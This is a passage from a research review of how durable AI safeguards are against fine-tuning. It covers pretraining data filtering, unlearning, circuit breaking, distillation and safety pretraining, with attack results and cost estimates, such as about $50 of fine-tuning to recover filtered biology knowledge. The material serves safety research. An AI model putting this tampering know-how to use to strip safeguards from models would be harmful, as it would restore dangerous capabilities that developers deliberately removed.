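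The blocklist tends to remove too much. On a set of labelled documents that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses", so filtering also removed a good deal of harmless biology from the training data. The most demanding arrangement, which used the classifier in both stages, added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

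| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, questions open to guesswork | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| WMDP-Bio, remaining questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

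A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest answer. Random guessing would score 25%, and neither filtered model reached 46% on the full set. O'Brien and colleagues therefore gave three other models the answer options without the questions, and removed the 405 questions that all three still got right. The remaining 868 are harder to guess.

On those 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models about 9 or 10, so filtering removed about half of the measured knowledge. Some of the remainder may be guesswork, because the filtered models fell to roughly chance when they had to rate each answer separately instead of comparing the options. When the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, both scores rose by about 2 points, so unfamiliarity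 with multiple-choice tests does not explain the gap.

Filtering did little harm to general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed it. One filter slightly raised the average over four general tests, and the other slightly lowered it.

### Fine-tuning the filtered models

The post-training safeguard in the comparison was circuit breaking, which acts on a model's internal activations. Developers train small added weights at several layers to keep the activations on harmless text unchanged and to make those on hazardous text orthogonal (at right angles) to the original ones, which scrambles the information that later layers need. A variant adds latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb the activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and train the model to resist.

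Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well. Circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple-choice questions and against prompts that included 16 worked examples. Filtering was slightly better when the model rated each answer separately and against automatically generated attack strings.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on research papers about the target subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs updated every weight and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted this training better than the models with circuit breaking, and O'Brien and colleagues reported that filtering improved on post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. Filtering came first in every test except one, which disturbed the activations directly and used multiple-choice questions. The same disturbances failed when the models rated each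 answer separately, so they may have taught the models a trick for answering multiple-choice questions.

O'Brien and colleagues plot the recovery without tabulating it, so it is harder to say how much knowledge came back. They describe the filtered models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe those 10,000 steps as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance. On that reading, the protection ends at roughly 10,000 steps. The plots also average the four runs, whereas a real attacker would use whichever kind of fine-tuning worked best.

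The benign fine-tuning test used the same settings but replaced the hazardous papers with Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. The result for the filtered models was almost certain, since the articles supplied little of the knowledge they lacked. The circuit breaking result is more informative because the model's knowledge of the subject returned without retraining on it, so that knowledge must have stayed in the weights.

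These were base models, so there were no refusals to test. They had no formal instruction tuning, although their midtraining data included more than 8 billion tokens of instructions and answers. They were also weak for their size. The unfiltered model scored 43.2% on the harder set of questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary open model from 2024, scored 64.6%. Fine-tuning therefore had only modest knowledge to restore, and the experiment does not show how long filtering would protect a model that knows more biology and learns faster.

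### What an attack costs

Pretraining one of these models took about 15,600 GPU-hours on H100 chips. O'Brien and colleagues report that their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, a later chip. If that is the time for one run, an attack takes about 34 GPU-hours, or about 0.2% of the GPU-hours used for pretraining.

The true figure is probably lower. Maiwald and colleagues take the 17 hours to cover all four runs, which puts a single full-parameter run at about 10 GPU-hours, or $50. The token counts support this estimate. The model is the same size in both cases, so the computation should be roughly proportional to the number of tokens. 305 million tokens is 0.055% of 550 billion, and the same share of 15,600 hours is about 9 hours.

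By either estimate, filtering raises the very small cost of fine-tuning at least tenfold, but the cost remains small. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run a few thousand more for very little money. They expect the shortage of good data to be a greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material might be harder to assemble. But O'Brien and colleagues also say that the link between the effort spent on such a dataset and its effect in fine-tuning is poorly understood.

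### Facts supplied in the prompt

Filtering removes facts from a model's memory, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly when given only the question, but did well when the prompt also contained the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore answer many questions that it could not answer from memory.

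Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use the supplied text, so the two safeguards complement each other. Models with both were also the most resistant across the other attacks. But no model, even with both safeguards, withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

How much this weakness matters depends on who is using the model. Someone who can already find the right passage gains less from a model that repeats it. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from the weakness, by training one filtered model and giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

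### Adding false documents

Besides filtering out hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the models false information. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other changed the text drastically and repeatedly brought in school-level cell biology. The researchers then mixed these documents into the midtraining data.

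The false documents made the models slightly slower to learn the subject under adversarial fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests they did not help, and they often raised the models' scores. This may have happened because the rewritten papers still contained plenty of biological vocabulary, which helped the models guess. The researchers also suspect that altering each document separately produced scattered errors instead of a consistent false picture. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this way of making false documents than against the general idea of training on them.

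### The same behaviour with different weights

*Deep Ignorance* compares safeguards that differ in many ways, so it cannot show that missing knowledge is why filtering lasted longer. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test by comparing models that behave alike and differ only in their training histories.

They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean standing in for the unwanted capability. They trained a second model, the oracle, on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's predictions on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was close to zero. They also trained a new, randomly initialized network to reproduce the same predictions.

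All three models now behaved as if they had never learned Korean. The researchers fine-tuned each of them on Korean text for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and compared the most successful attacks. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the new network and the oracle, which learned it at about the same speed. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted capability, showed the same pattern.

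This is strong evidence that a capability can survive in the weights after it has disappeared from a model's behaviour. It also counts against a purely behavioural version of the KL explanation. The safeguard was fragile even though training had moved the bilingual model's predictions away from their starting point and all the way to those of a model without Korean. The experiment did not rule out that the weights had stayed close to their original values.

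Perfectly filtered models are rarely available to copy, so Lee and colleagues tried the same thing with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a capability from a finished model. They used three methods:

- Gradient difference makes the unwanted text less likely and the rest more likely.
- Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when it reads unwanted text.
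- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the internal activations on unwanted text in a random direction.

Fine-tuning easily reversed all three unlearning methods. The researchers then distilled each unlearned model, training a new network to reproduce its predictions. The new networks relearned the capability much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The gain was smaller when the unlearning had gone badly. In arithmetic, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the tasks it was supposed to keep, compared with 80% for maximum entropy, and the network distilled from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning.

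Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. If θ stands for the weights and *N* for random noise, they start the student from

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where α sets how much of the old network to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 the student keeps all of the old weights, and with both at 1 it starts afresh. The more of the old network they discarded, the more slowly the repaired model relearned the unwanted capability, and the more computation the repair took. At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

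The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. It slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

### Filtering by token and the effect of scale

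If a farming document contains one paragraph on disease, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole document, but a finer filter can remove just that paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested finer filtering by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They used a small classifier to label each token as medical or not, then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the model could still read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

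They measured the effect by asking how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly. If the filtered model used an amount *C* and reached a loss *L* on medical text, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}(L)}$$

where the denominator is the computation with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with placeholders and about 30 with document filtering. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical examinations, with no clear loss in science outside biology or in the humanities.

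The figure of 7,000 applies to the model before any attack. The differences were much smaller when the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical text and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as the one with RMU, but the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering was therefore only slightly more durable than unlearning here, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found it more than ten times as durable as circuit breaking. The studies used different subjects, model sizes, unlearning methods and measures of recovery, so the factor of ten can't be assumed to hold for filtering in general.

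Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical test on models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters and added a new safeguard. Their document filter removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. They then used some of the removed text as negative examples. Once every 50 steps of pretraining, they changed the weights to make this text less likely. In simplified form, the update is

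$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;\mathcal{D}_F)$$

where ℓ is the prediction loss, $\mathcal{D}_F$ the medical text, η the current learning rate and *c* a multiplier. Ordinary training subtracts this gradient to reduce the loss, and here the sign is reversed.

For each model, they chose the fine-tuning settings that worked fastest and counted the tokens of medical papers needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on similar papers. The largest models gave these results:

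| Safeguard | Tokens needed | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Suppression did most of its damage in medicine. It raised the largest model's loss by 4.09 on medical questions and 0.59 on biology questions, compared with 1.27 and 0.44 for filtering alone. The advantage over filtering also grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Glarou and Jaggi tried six other training objectives in the smallest model, several of which specified what the model should predict in place of the medical text, but none worked as well as making that text less likely.

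Even the largest amount in the table, 2.09 million tokens, is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million. Much of this difference probably comes from the measure, because a model can reduce its average loss on medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes far less text than learning enough facts to answer questions.

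Filtering opens a wider gap in larger models, but closing it takes less fine-tuning relative to pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model needed 0.13 million tokens of fine-tuning to overcome filtering and their largest needed 0.10 million, while the amount of pretraining rose about ninefold. As a share of pretraining, the fine-tuning needed therefore fell by a factor of about twelve. Rathi and Radford found a similar decline.

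Protein models, which learn from biological sequences instead of text, showed a different trend. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models lost more ability and needed more fine-tuning to recover it, even as a share of pretraining. But these models all trained on the same number of pretraining tokens, while larger models in the two medical studies trained on more, so the shares are not directly comparable. The protection was still weak in absolute terms, since restoring the largest model's performance cost less than $80.

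### Does missing information guarantee slow learning?

The case for filtering assumes that a model without certain information will be slow to acquire it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. The speed of learning also depends on how the weights respond to training, and two models with the same information can respond very differently. When they re-tested the *Deep Ignorance* models, they found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse without any change in the information either model contained.

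They conclude that safety pretraining may add little or no tamper resistance. Their evidence does not fully support this, because the runs lasted only 293 updates, compared with 10,000 in the original study. It does establish that a difference in recovery speed is not a direct measure of missing knowledge.

Rosati and colleagues illustrate the separation between information and speed with a model that has a single weight, which bears on whether early lessons last. The weight starts at zero and receives *T* updates. One of them, at position *i* (counting from zero), pulls it towards a harmful label *Y*, which is either 1 or −1, and all the others pull it towards zero. With learning rate η, the final weight is

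$$\theta = \eta(1-\eta)^{T-i-1}\,Y$$

The harmful example sets the weight to η*Y*, and each later update multiplies it by 1 − η. The earlier the harmful example comes, the smaller the weight becomes and the longer fine-tuning takes to restore it. But the label can always be determined from the sign of the weight, so the amount of information about the label stays the same.

Experiments on a 160-million-parameter language model showed the same tendency. The later the target material came in a stream of other training data, the less fine-tuning it took to restore the target ability. This fits ordinary forgetting better than the lateness explanation, although the experiments concern unwanted abilities, not safety.

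### What the removal experiments test

The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* does not test most of the competing explanations for why safety training is shallow. The filtered models were never taught to refuse, so they have no safety behaviour for fine-tuning to overwrite, and no KL penalty held them near an earlier model. The experiment does not vary timing either, since every filtered model had a filter in both pretraining and midtraining.

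Glarou and Jaggi did vary the timing, starting suppression at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% or after 60%. The number of suppression steps was the same each time, and the effects on general ability were similar. Contrary to the idea that safety training is shallow because it comes late, the latest start gave the most durable result at every model size tested. In the model with 521 million parameters, overcoming suppression that started at 60% took 16 times as much fine-tuning as overcoming the filter alone, compared with 13.5 times for suppression that started at the beginning. Early suppression did less damage to that model's ability in biology, so it may still be the better choice overall.

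In the same study, suppression during pretraining lasted far longer than RMU applied afterwards with the same number of medical tokens. This doesn't establish that RMU's lateness caused the difference, because the two stages used different methods. Suppression during pretraining also alternated with ordinary learning, which could repair accidental damage.

Filtering cannot separate explanations based on the volume of training data from the capability explanation, because removing text changes both the balance of the data and what the model can do. Elasticity, a model's tendency to revert towards the data it was trained on most, would restore hazardous knowledge in a model with circuit breaking, which was trained on the hazardous papers, but not in a filtered model, which wasn't. It would also explain why the formerly bilingual model relearned Korean so fast.

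The capability explanation passes its main test, because models that lacked a capability generally took longer to acquire it than models that had only learned to hide it took to recover it. But the strictest form of the explanation, that safety lasts only if the model never learns the capability, looks too strong. Lee and colleagues made a learned capability hard to recover by discarding part of the network and repairing the rest. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, suppression made medical knowledge harder to restore even when the medical documents stayed in the corpus.

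*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) offers another exception. Its method confines the unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training, so that developers can delete those weights afterwards. In one setting, deletion produced a compute penalty (the loss of ability, expressed as equivalent training compute) of 88% on biology, compared with 95% for filtering. The deciding factor seems to be whether the released weights still hold the capability in a form that training can easily revive. Preventing the model from ever learning it is one way to ensure that they do not.

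Filtering can also affect how well later safety training works. Rathi and Radford taught their largest models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They suggest the task was easy for the placeholder model because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

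That shortcut would not help with most harmful requests, which use familiar words. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as willingness to comply.

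## Adding refusals and moral explanation to the pretraining data

Deleting documents from the pretraining data keeps a model from learning the facts in them, but making it less willing to help with harmful requests may require a different method. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web pages as safe ones and added refusals and moral explanations to the corpus. They pretrained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on this corpus and compared it with a model of the same size pretrained on ordinary data.

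### Rewriting harmful pages

The starting corpus was the one used to train SmolLM, a family of small open models. It consists of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. The researchers first gave each document a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored a sample. Two cheaper models, Qwen2.5-7B and a small classifier trained on the sample, each scored the rest. The researchers kept the higher of the two scores because they would rather flag harmless text than miss harmful text.

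That choice risks flagging harmless documents. Llama-3.1-8B, a scorer they tried and rejected, gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Qwen2.5-7B was more reliable, but the combined score still flagged some documents that GPT-4o-mini had rated as safe.

Llama-3.1-8B then rewrote the documents with scores from 1 to 3, following instructions to put sensitive ideas in context, explain why they are sensitive and make every sentence safe to read on its own. Twelve prompts specified formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and the rewriting produced more than 100 billion tokens. In one example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The method is supposed to preserve facts, but the part of the conversation printed in the paper doesn't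 mention Duluth or 1920.

The researchers turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into RefuseWeb, a set of dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines. The second speaker acknowledges the request without judging the first, explains what is wrong with it and, where possible, suggests an alternative. For variety, the researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations. They also used Llama-3.1-8B to turn these dialogues into articles in the style of educational websites, which they called moral education data.

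### Marking harmful text

Another version of the method keeps harmful text in the corpus and labels it. The researchers inserted a special marker at random before about 5% of the words in unsafe passages, and never in safe ones. To predict such text well, a model has to estimate how likely it is that the passage is unsafe. If τ is the marker and *y* the text so far, the ideal prediction is roughly

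$$\pi(\tau \mid y) \approx 0.05 \times P(\text{unsafe} \mid y)$$

The marker's probability can therefore serve as a harm detector inside the model. Marking 5% of positions gave a lower attack success rate than marking 3% or 10%.

SafeBeam uses this detector while the model is writing. It is a form of beam search, in which a program keeps several drafts of an answer and extends the most probable ones. With *k* drafts, each step works as follows:

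1. Extend each draft with each of its *N* most probable next tokens, which gives *k* × *N* longer drafts.
2. For each longer draft, calculate the probability that the marker would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest marker probability.
4. Keep the *k* most probable drafts among the rest, and repeat.

Because SafeBeam only ranks the drafts against each other, it discards half of them even when all are harmless and keeps some even when all are harmful. It also needs much more computation than ordinary beam search, since the model has to look one token ahead in every longer draft. It does not protect against someone who has the weights, because they can generate text without it.

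### What happened after fine-tuning

After pretraining, all the models received supervised fine-tuning on the same general chat dataset and two safety datasets, with refusals making up about 10% of the mixture. Models that had seen the marker in pretraining also received some marked examples. None of this training used a KL penalty. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and measured ASR again.

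| Model | Base model | After safety training | After GSM8K | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% | 88% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% | 80% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 72% |

The standard model lost nearly all of its safety training, even though it was trained without a KL penalty to keep it close to the base model. Safety training can therefore be fragile without a KL penalty.

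Maini and colleagues conclude that SafeLM is highly robust and that its ASR increased only marginally. The absolute increases support them best. ASR rose by 37.2 percentage points in the standard model, 22.3 in the safety-pretrained model and 8.3 with SafeBeam, and the safety-pretrained model had a lower ASR than the standard model at every stage. But the safety-pretrained model's rise from 0.7% to 23.0% is hard to call marginal. Maini and colleagues also describe the standard model's increase as nearly fourfold, but by their own figures it was 24-fold.

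A critic of the paper calculated the recovered shares in the last column and drew a different conclusion. All three models returned most of the way to their starting behaviour, so the safety-pretrained ones had a lower ASR at the end mainly because they had started with a lower one. The critic also noted that safety pretraining reduced the base model's ASR by a factor of 1.5, or 3.8 with SafeBeam, while ordinary safety training reduced the standard model's ASR by a factor of 28.

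The advantage of safety pretraining after GSM8K can be split into a part due to the lower start and a part due to the lower recovered share:

$$38.8 - 23.0 \;\approx\; \underbrace{0.88 \times (44.1 - 28.8)}_{\text{lower start: } 13.5} \;+\; \underbrace{(0.88 - 0.80) \times 28.8}_{\text{lower recovered share: } 2.3}$$

About 85% of the advantage comes from the lower starting point, or 94% with SafeBeam. The remaining 2.3 points could easily be chance. For example, if an ASR of 23% came from 500 requests, its standard error alone would be 1.9 points.

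The critic is therefore right about the safety that post-training added, since most of it disappeared however the model was pretrained. But the safety that came from pretraining seems to have survived. The two base models differed by 15.3 points, and they still differed by 15.8 after safety training and mathematics training. On these figures, safety pretraining did little to make later safety training last, but it left the model safer once most of that training's effect was gone.

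Elasticity would predict this result, because a model that returns to its pretraining distribution becomes safer if that distribution is safer. SafeLM was also trained on far more safety text than ordinary post-training provides. The model card for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* lists 600 billion training tokens. If the model was trained on the rewritten pages once, they made up about a sixth of that total, compared with the estimated 0.03% for Olmo 3's safety training. But the lateness explanation predicts the same result, since SafeLM's safety text also came earlier in training, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

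The recovered shares are approximate because, as in the study by Sam and colleagues, the base models were evaluated on a different test from the later models. A better baseline would be each base model fine-tuned on ordinary chat without refusals, then tested on the same requests as the finished models. This would show how often the model complies when it can follow instructions but has had no safety training.

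The SafeBeam results suggest that fine-tuning leaves the model's ability to recognize harmful text largely intact. SafeBeam depends on the model's estimate that a text is harmful, and it lowered ASR by 60% in the base model and by 64% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, relative to the safety-pretrained model without it. This agrees with the view of Guo and colleagues that fine-tuning disrupts the step from recognition to refusal.

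### Which additions helped

To find out which data mattered, Maini and colleagues built up the corpus in steps and repeated the GSM8K test each time. None of these versions used SafeBeam.

| Pretraining data | ASR after GSM8K | Average of nine general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
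| Plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% (20.0% in the paper's text) | 42.9% |

The paper gives two values for the last step, 23.0% and 20.0%. The 23.0% appears in both the chart of these steps and the chart of the main results, where the same recipe is called "safety pretraining". The 20.0% appears only in the text and is probably a mistake or a leftover from an earlier run.

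Moral education brought a gain of 2.1 points by the chart and 5.1 by the text, compared with 8.5 for refusals and 10.2 for rewritten documents, although Maini and colleagues write that it brought the largest gain. Its gain may have been smaller because it was added last and drew on the same harmful pages as the refusals. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that explaining the reasons for a refusal makes safety much more durable. They also don't properly test the narrowness explanation, because the refusals in RefuseWeb already give reasons and the amount of safety text grew at every step.

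General ability stayed about the same, but the tests could not have detected much change because the models scored so low. Their scores were 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 4.7% to 7.7% on GSM8K. The paper is also inconsistent about excessive refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but the models showed no such loss when tested on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

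Surprisingly, the model pretrained only on the safest text (second row) complied with more harmful requests than the one pretrained on everything. This counts against the explanation that safety training fails because pretraining has taught the model harmful behaviour, since this model was trained on very little harmful text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model which has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them.

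Their explanation is plausible but not the only one. The scoring method flagged many harmless documents, so the safest subset probably also lacked ordinary writing about crime, war and medicine. The paper also reports only the final ASR for this model, so its safety training may have faded more, or the model may have been more compliant from the start.

Maini and colleagues also tested when to introduce the marker. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, ASR was about 8% for a model pretrained with the marker and about 30% for a model given standard pretraining and marked examples only in fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning cannot undo what a model learned in pretraining. But 8% matches the result for the complete recipe with SafeBeam, so the first model was probably also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. It is fairer to compare each model with how it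 would have scored without the marker. Adding the marker in pretraining and using SafeBeam cut ASR from 23.0% to 8.3%, while adding the marker only in fine-tuning cut it from 38.8% to about 30%. The reduction is still larger with pretraining, but pretraining also supplied far more marked text. Sam and colleagues later used similar data to study timing more directly.

### Toxic text and the concept of toxicity

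*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason for the poor result with only safe text. It argues that a model needs a clear internal concept of toxicity before later training can suppress toxicity, and that the model forms this concept by reading toxic text.

The argument starts from how networks store concepts. A network often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations, and it has to fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, and changing one concept disturbs others. For a concept *i* with unit direction $v_i$, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

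$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If *N* concepts share *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement among them cannot be smaller than

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

Li and colleagues tested this on a tiny network with 12 features in 4 dimensions, for which the bound is 0.43. Features with plenty of training data had an entanglement of about 0.8. A feature that appeared rarely was more entangled than the others, but its entanglement fell toward theirs as the researchers added examples of it.

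They then trained language models with about a billion parameters each. The clean data came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic data from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of clean text constant and varied the toxic text from 0% to 25% of the total, so the datasets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

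To look for the concept of toxicity, they trained linear classifiers on the outputs of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. With 25% toxic data, the classifiers were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate at recognising toxic text. The difference is small, but the number of highly accurate heads also increased, and those are the heads that matter for steering. Steering means shifting a model's activations as it writes. Here, they shifted the activations of 30 selected heads away from toxicity.

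The next table compares models with no toxic data in their training data to models with 10% toxic data, using prompts from two public datasets. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic text.

| Safeguard | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
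| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained with toxic data wrote more toxic text than the clean model when neither had a safeguard, but less when any of the safeguards was applied to both. With steering, this benefit grew as the share of toxic data rose to 10% and then shrank, though even at 25% the steered models were less toxic than the steered clean model.

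The size of the benefit depends on the method. It was less than 3 points on either dataset with supervised fine-tuning, the method used for SafeLM, but 11 and 17 points with preference optimisation. Strong steering shows the largest differences, but it also did more damage to the model with toxic data, raising its prediction loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model.

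Comparing settings that did similar damage is fairer. Under medium steering, the model with toxic data had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. At these settings, the model with toxic data scored much better than the clean model on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no better on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

Li and colleagues also attacked the models by adding automatically generated strings to 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the one trained with toxic data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. That 7.5-point gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it may be chance. The steering had also damaged the second model more.

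This work gives reasonable evidence that exposing a model to some toxic text helps a developer suppress toxicity later. It gives little evidence about how long the suppression lasts, because the researchers measured the models with the safeguards in place and did not then fine-tune them for another purpose.

### Attacks on a filtered model

In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues test durability on two instruction-tuned models with 1.7 billion parameters from Maini and colleagues. One was the standard model, and the other was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues do not name the exact version of the filtered model, but their description fits the one pretrained only on safe documents. The file name of the released SafeLM, by contrast, lists rewriting, refusals and moral education. The test therefore concerns the removal of harmful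 text and should not count as a failed replication of SafeLM.

The fine-tuning attack was much harsher than fine-tuning on GSM8K. The researchers trained each model on 3,900 harmful requests with harmful answers, making five passes over the data in 1,218 steps. One version updated every weight and another used LoRA. They also tried few-shot prompts, which show the model examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the real request. Other attacks used automatically generated text or changed the model's internal activations directly. GPT-4o judged the answers to 250 new requests by whether the model tried to comply and whether it gave useful help.

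The filtered models resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the standard ones and were substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompts. These results are averages over several variants, because the researchers also added other safeguards to each model. Circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on harmful text, worked well on both kinds of model, but training them to comply with harmful requests while giving useless answers did not work well.

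In biology, O'Brien and colleagues had found that filtering the pretraining data protected against thousands of steps of fine-tuning on hazardous papers. For harmful requests in general, however, removing the text from pretraining gave almost no protection against fine-tuning and made one kind of prompt attack easier. The researchers who found this caution that models as small as theirs may not be a good guide to larger ones.

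### Knowledge and propensities

To explain the contrast, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unwanted behaviour. The first requires precise knowledge, such as the facts needed for a laboratory procedure, which a model can acquire only from a small set of documents. The second is a propensity, a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request. They suspect that filtering can produce durable safeguards against the first but not the second. On this view, the claim that models need to see bad data to become good applies only to propensities.

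An attacker should also need less data to make a model comply with harmful requests than to teach it biology it lacks. The model already learns to comply from harmless questions and answers, so a few harmful examples only have to extend that habit to new subjects, whereas the attacker would have to supply the missing biology in full.

Rathi and Radford add that later refusal training is harder for toxicity than for a subject filtered out of the pretraining data, because the model can no longer use unfamiliar words as a clue. Earlier studies they cite found that models pretrained on a smaller amount of toxic text were worse at recognising it.

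*No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators, rather than language models, on data with different proportions of unsafe pictures. Filtering reduced the rate of unsafe output, but some remained even when the filter left no unsafe pictures. With a text encoder designed for safety, 9.6% of images were still unsafe. The paper attributes the remaining unsafe output to the model's ability to combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture. Further training on only safe images raised the unsafe rate for every training mixture. In the model with the safer encoder, the rate rose by 9.4 percentage points.

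These results fit the hypothesis, but they also suggest that a better distinction may be whether a model can assemble the unwanted behaviour from the remaining data. Lee and colleagues found that models trained without Korean or without multiplication were slow to learn them, although a language and an arithmetic skill are neither isolated facts nor propensities. A model can't easily assemble either one from the rest of the corpus, whereas it can assemble an unsafe image or a compliant answer.

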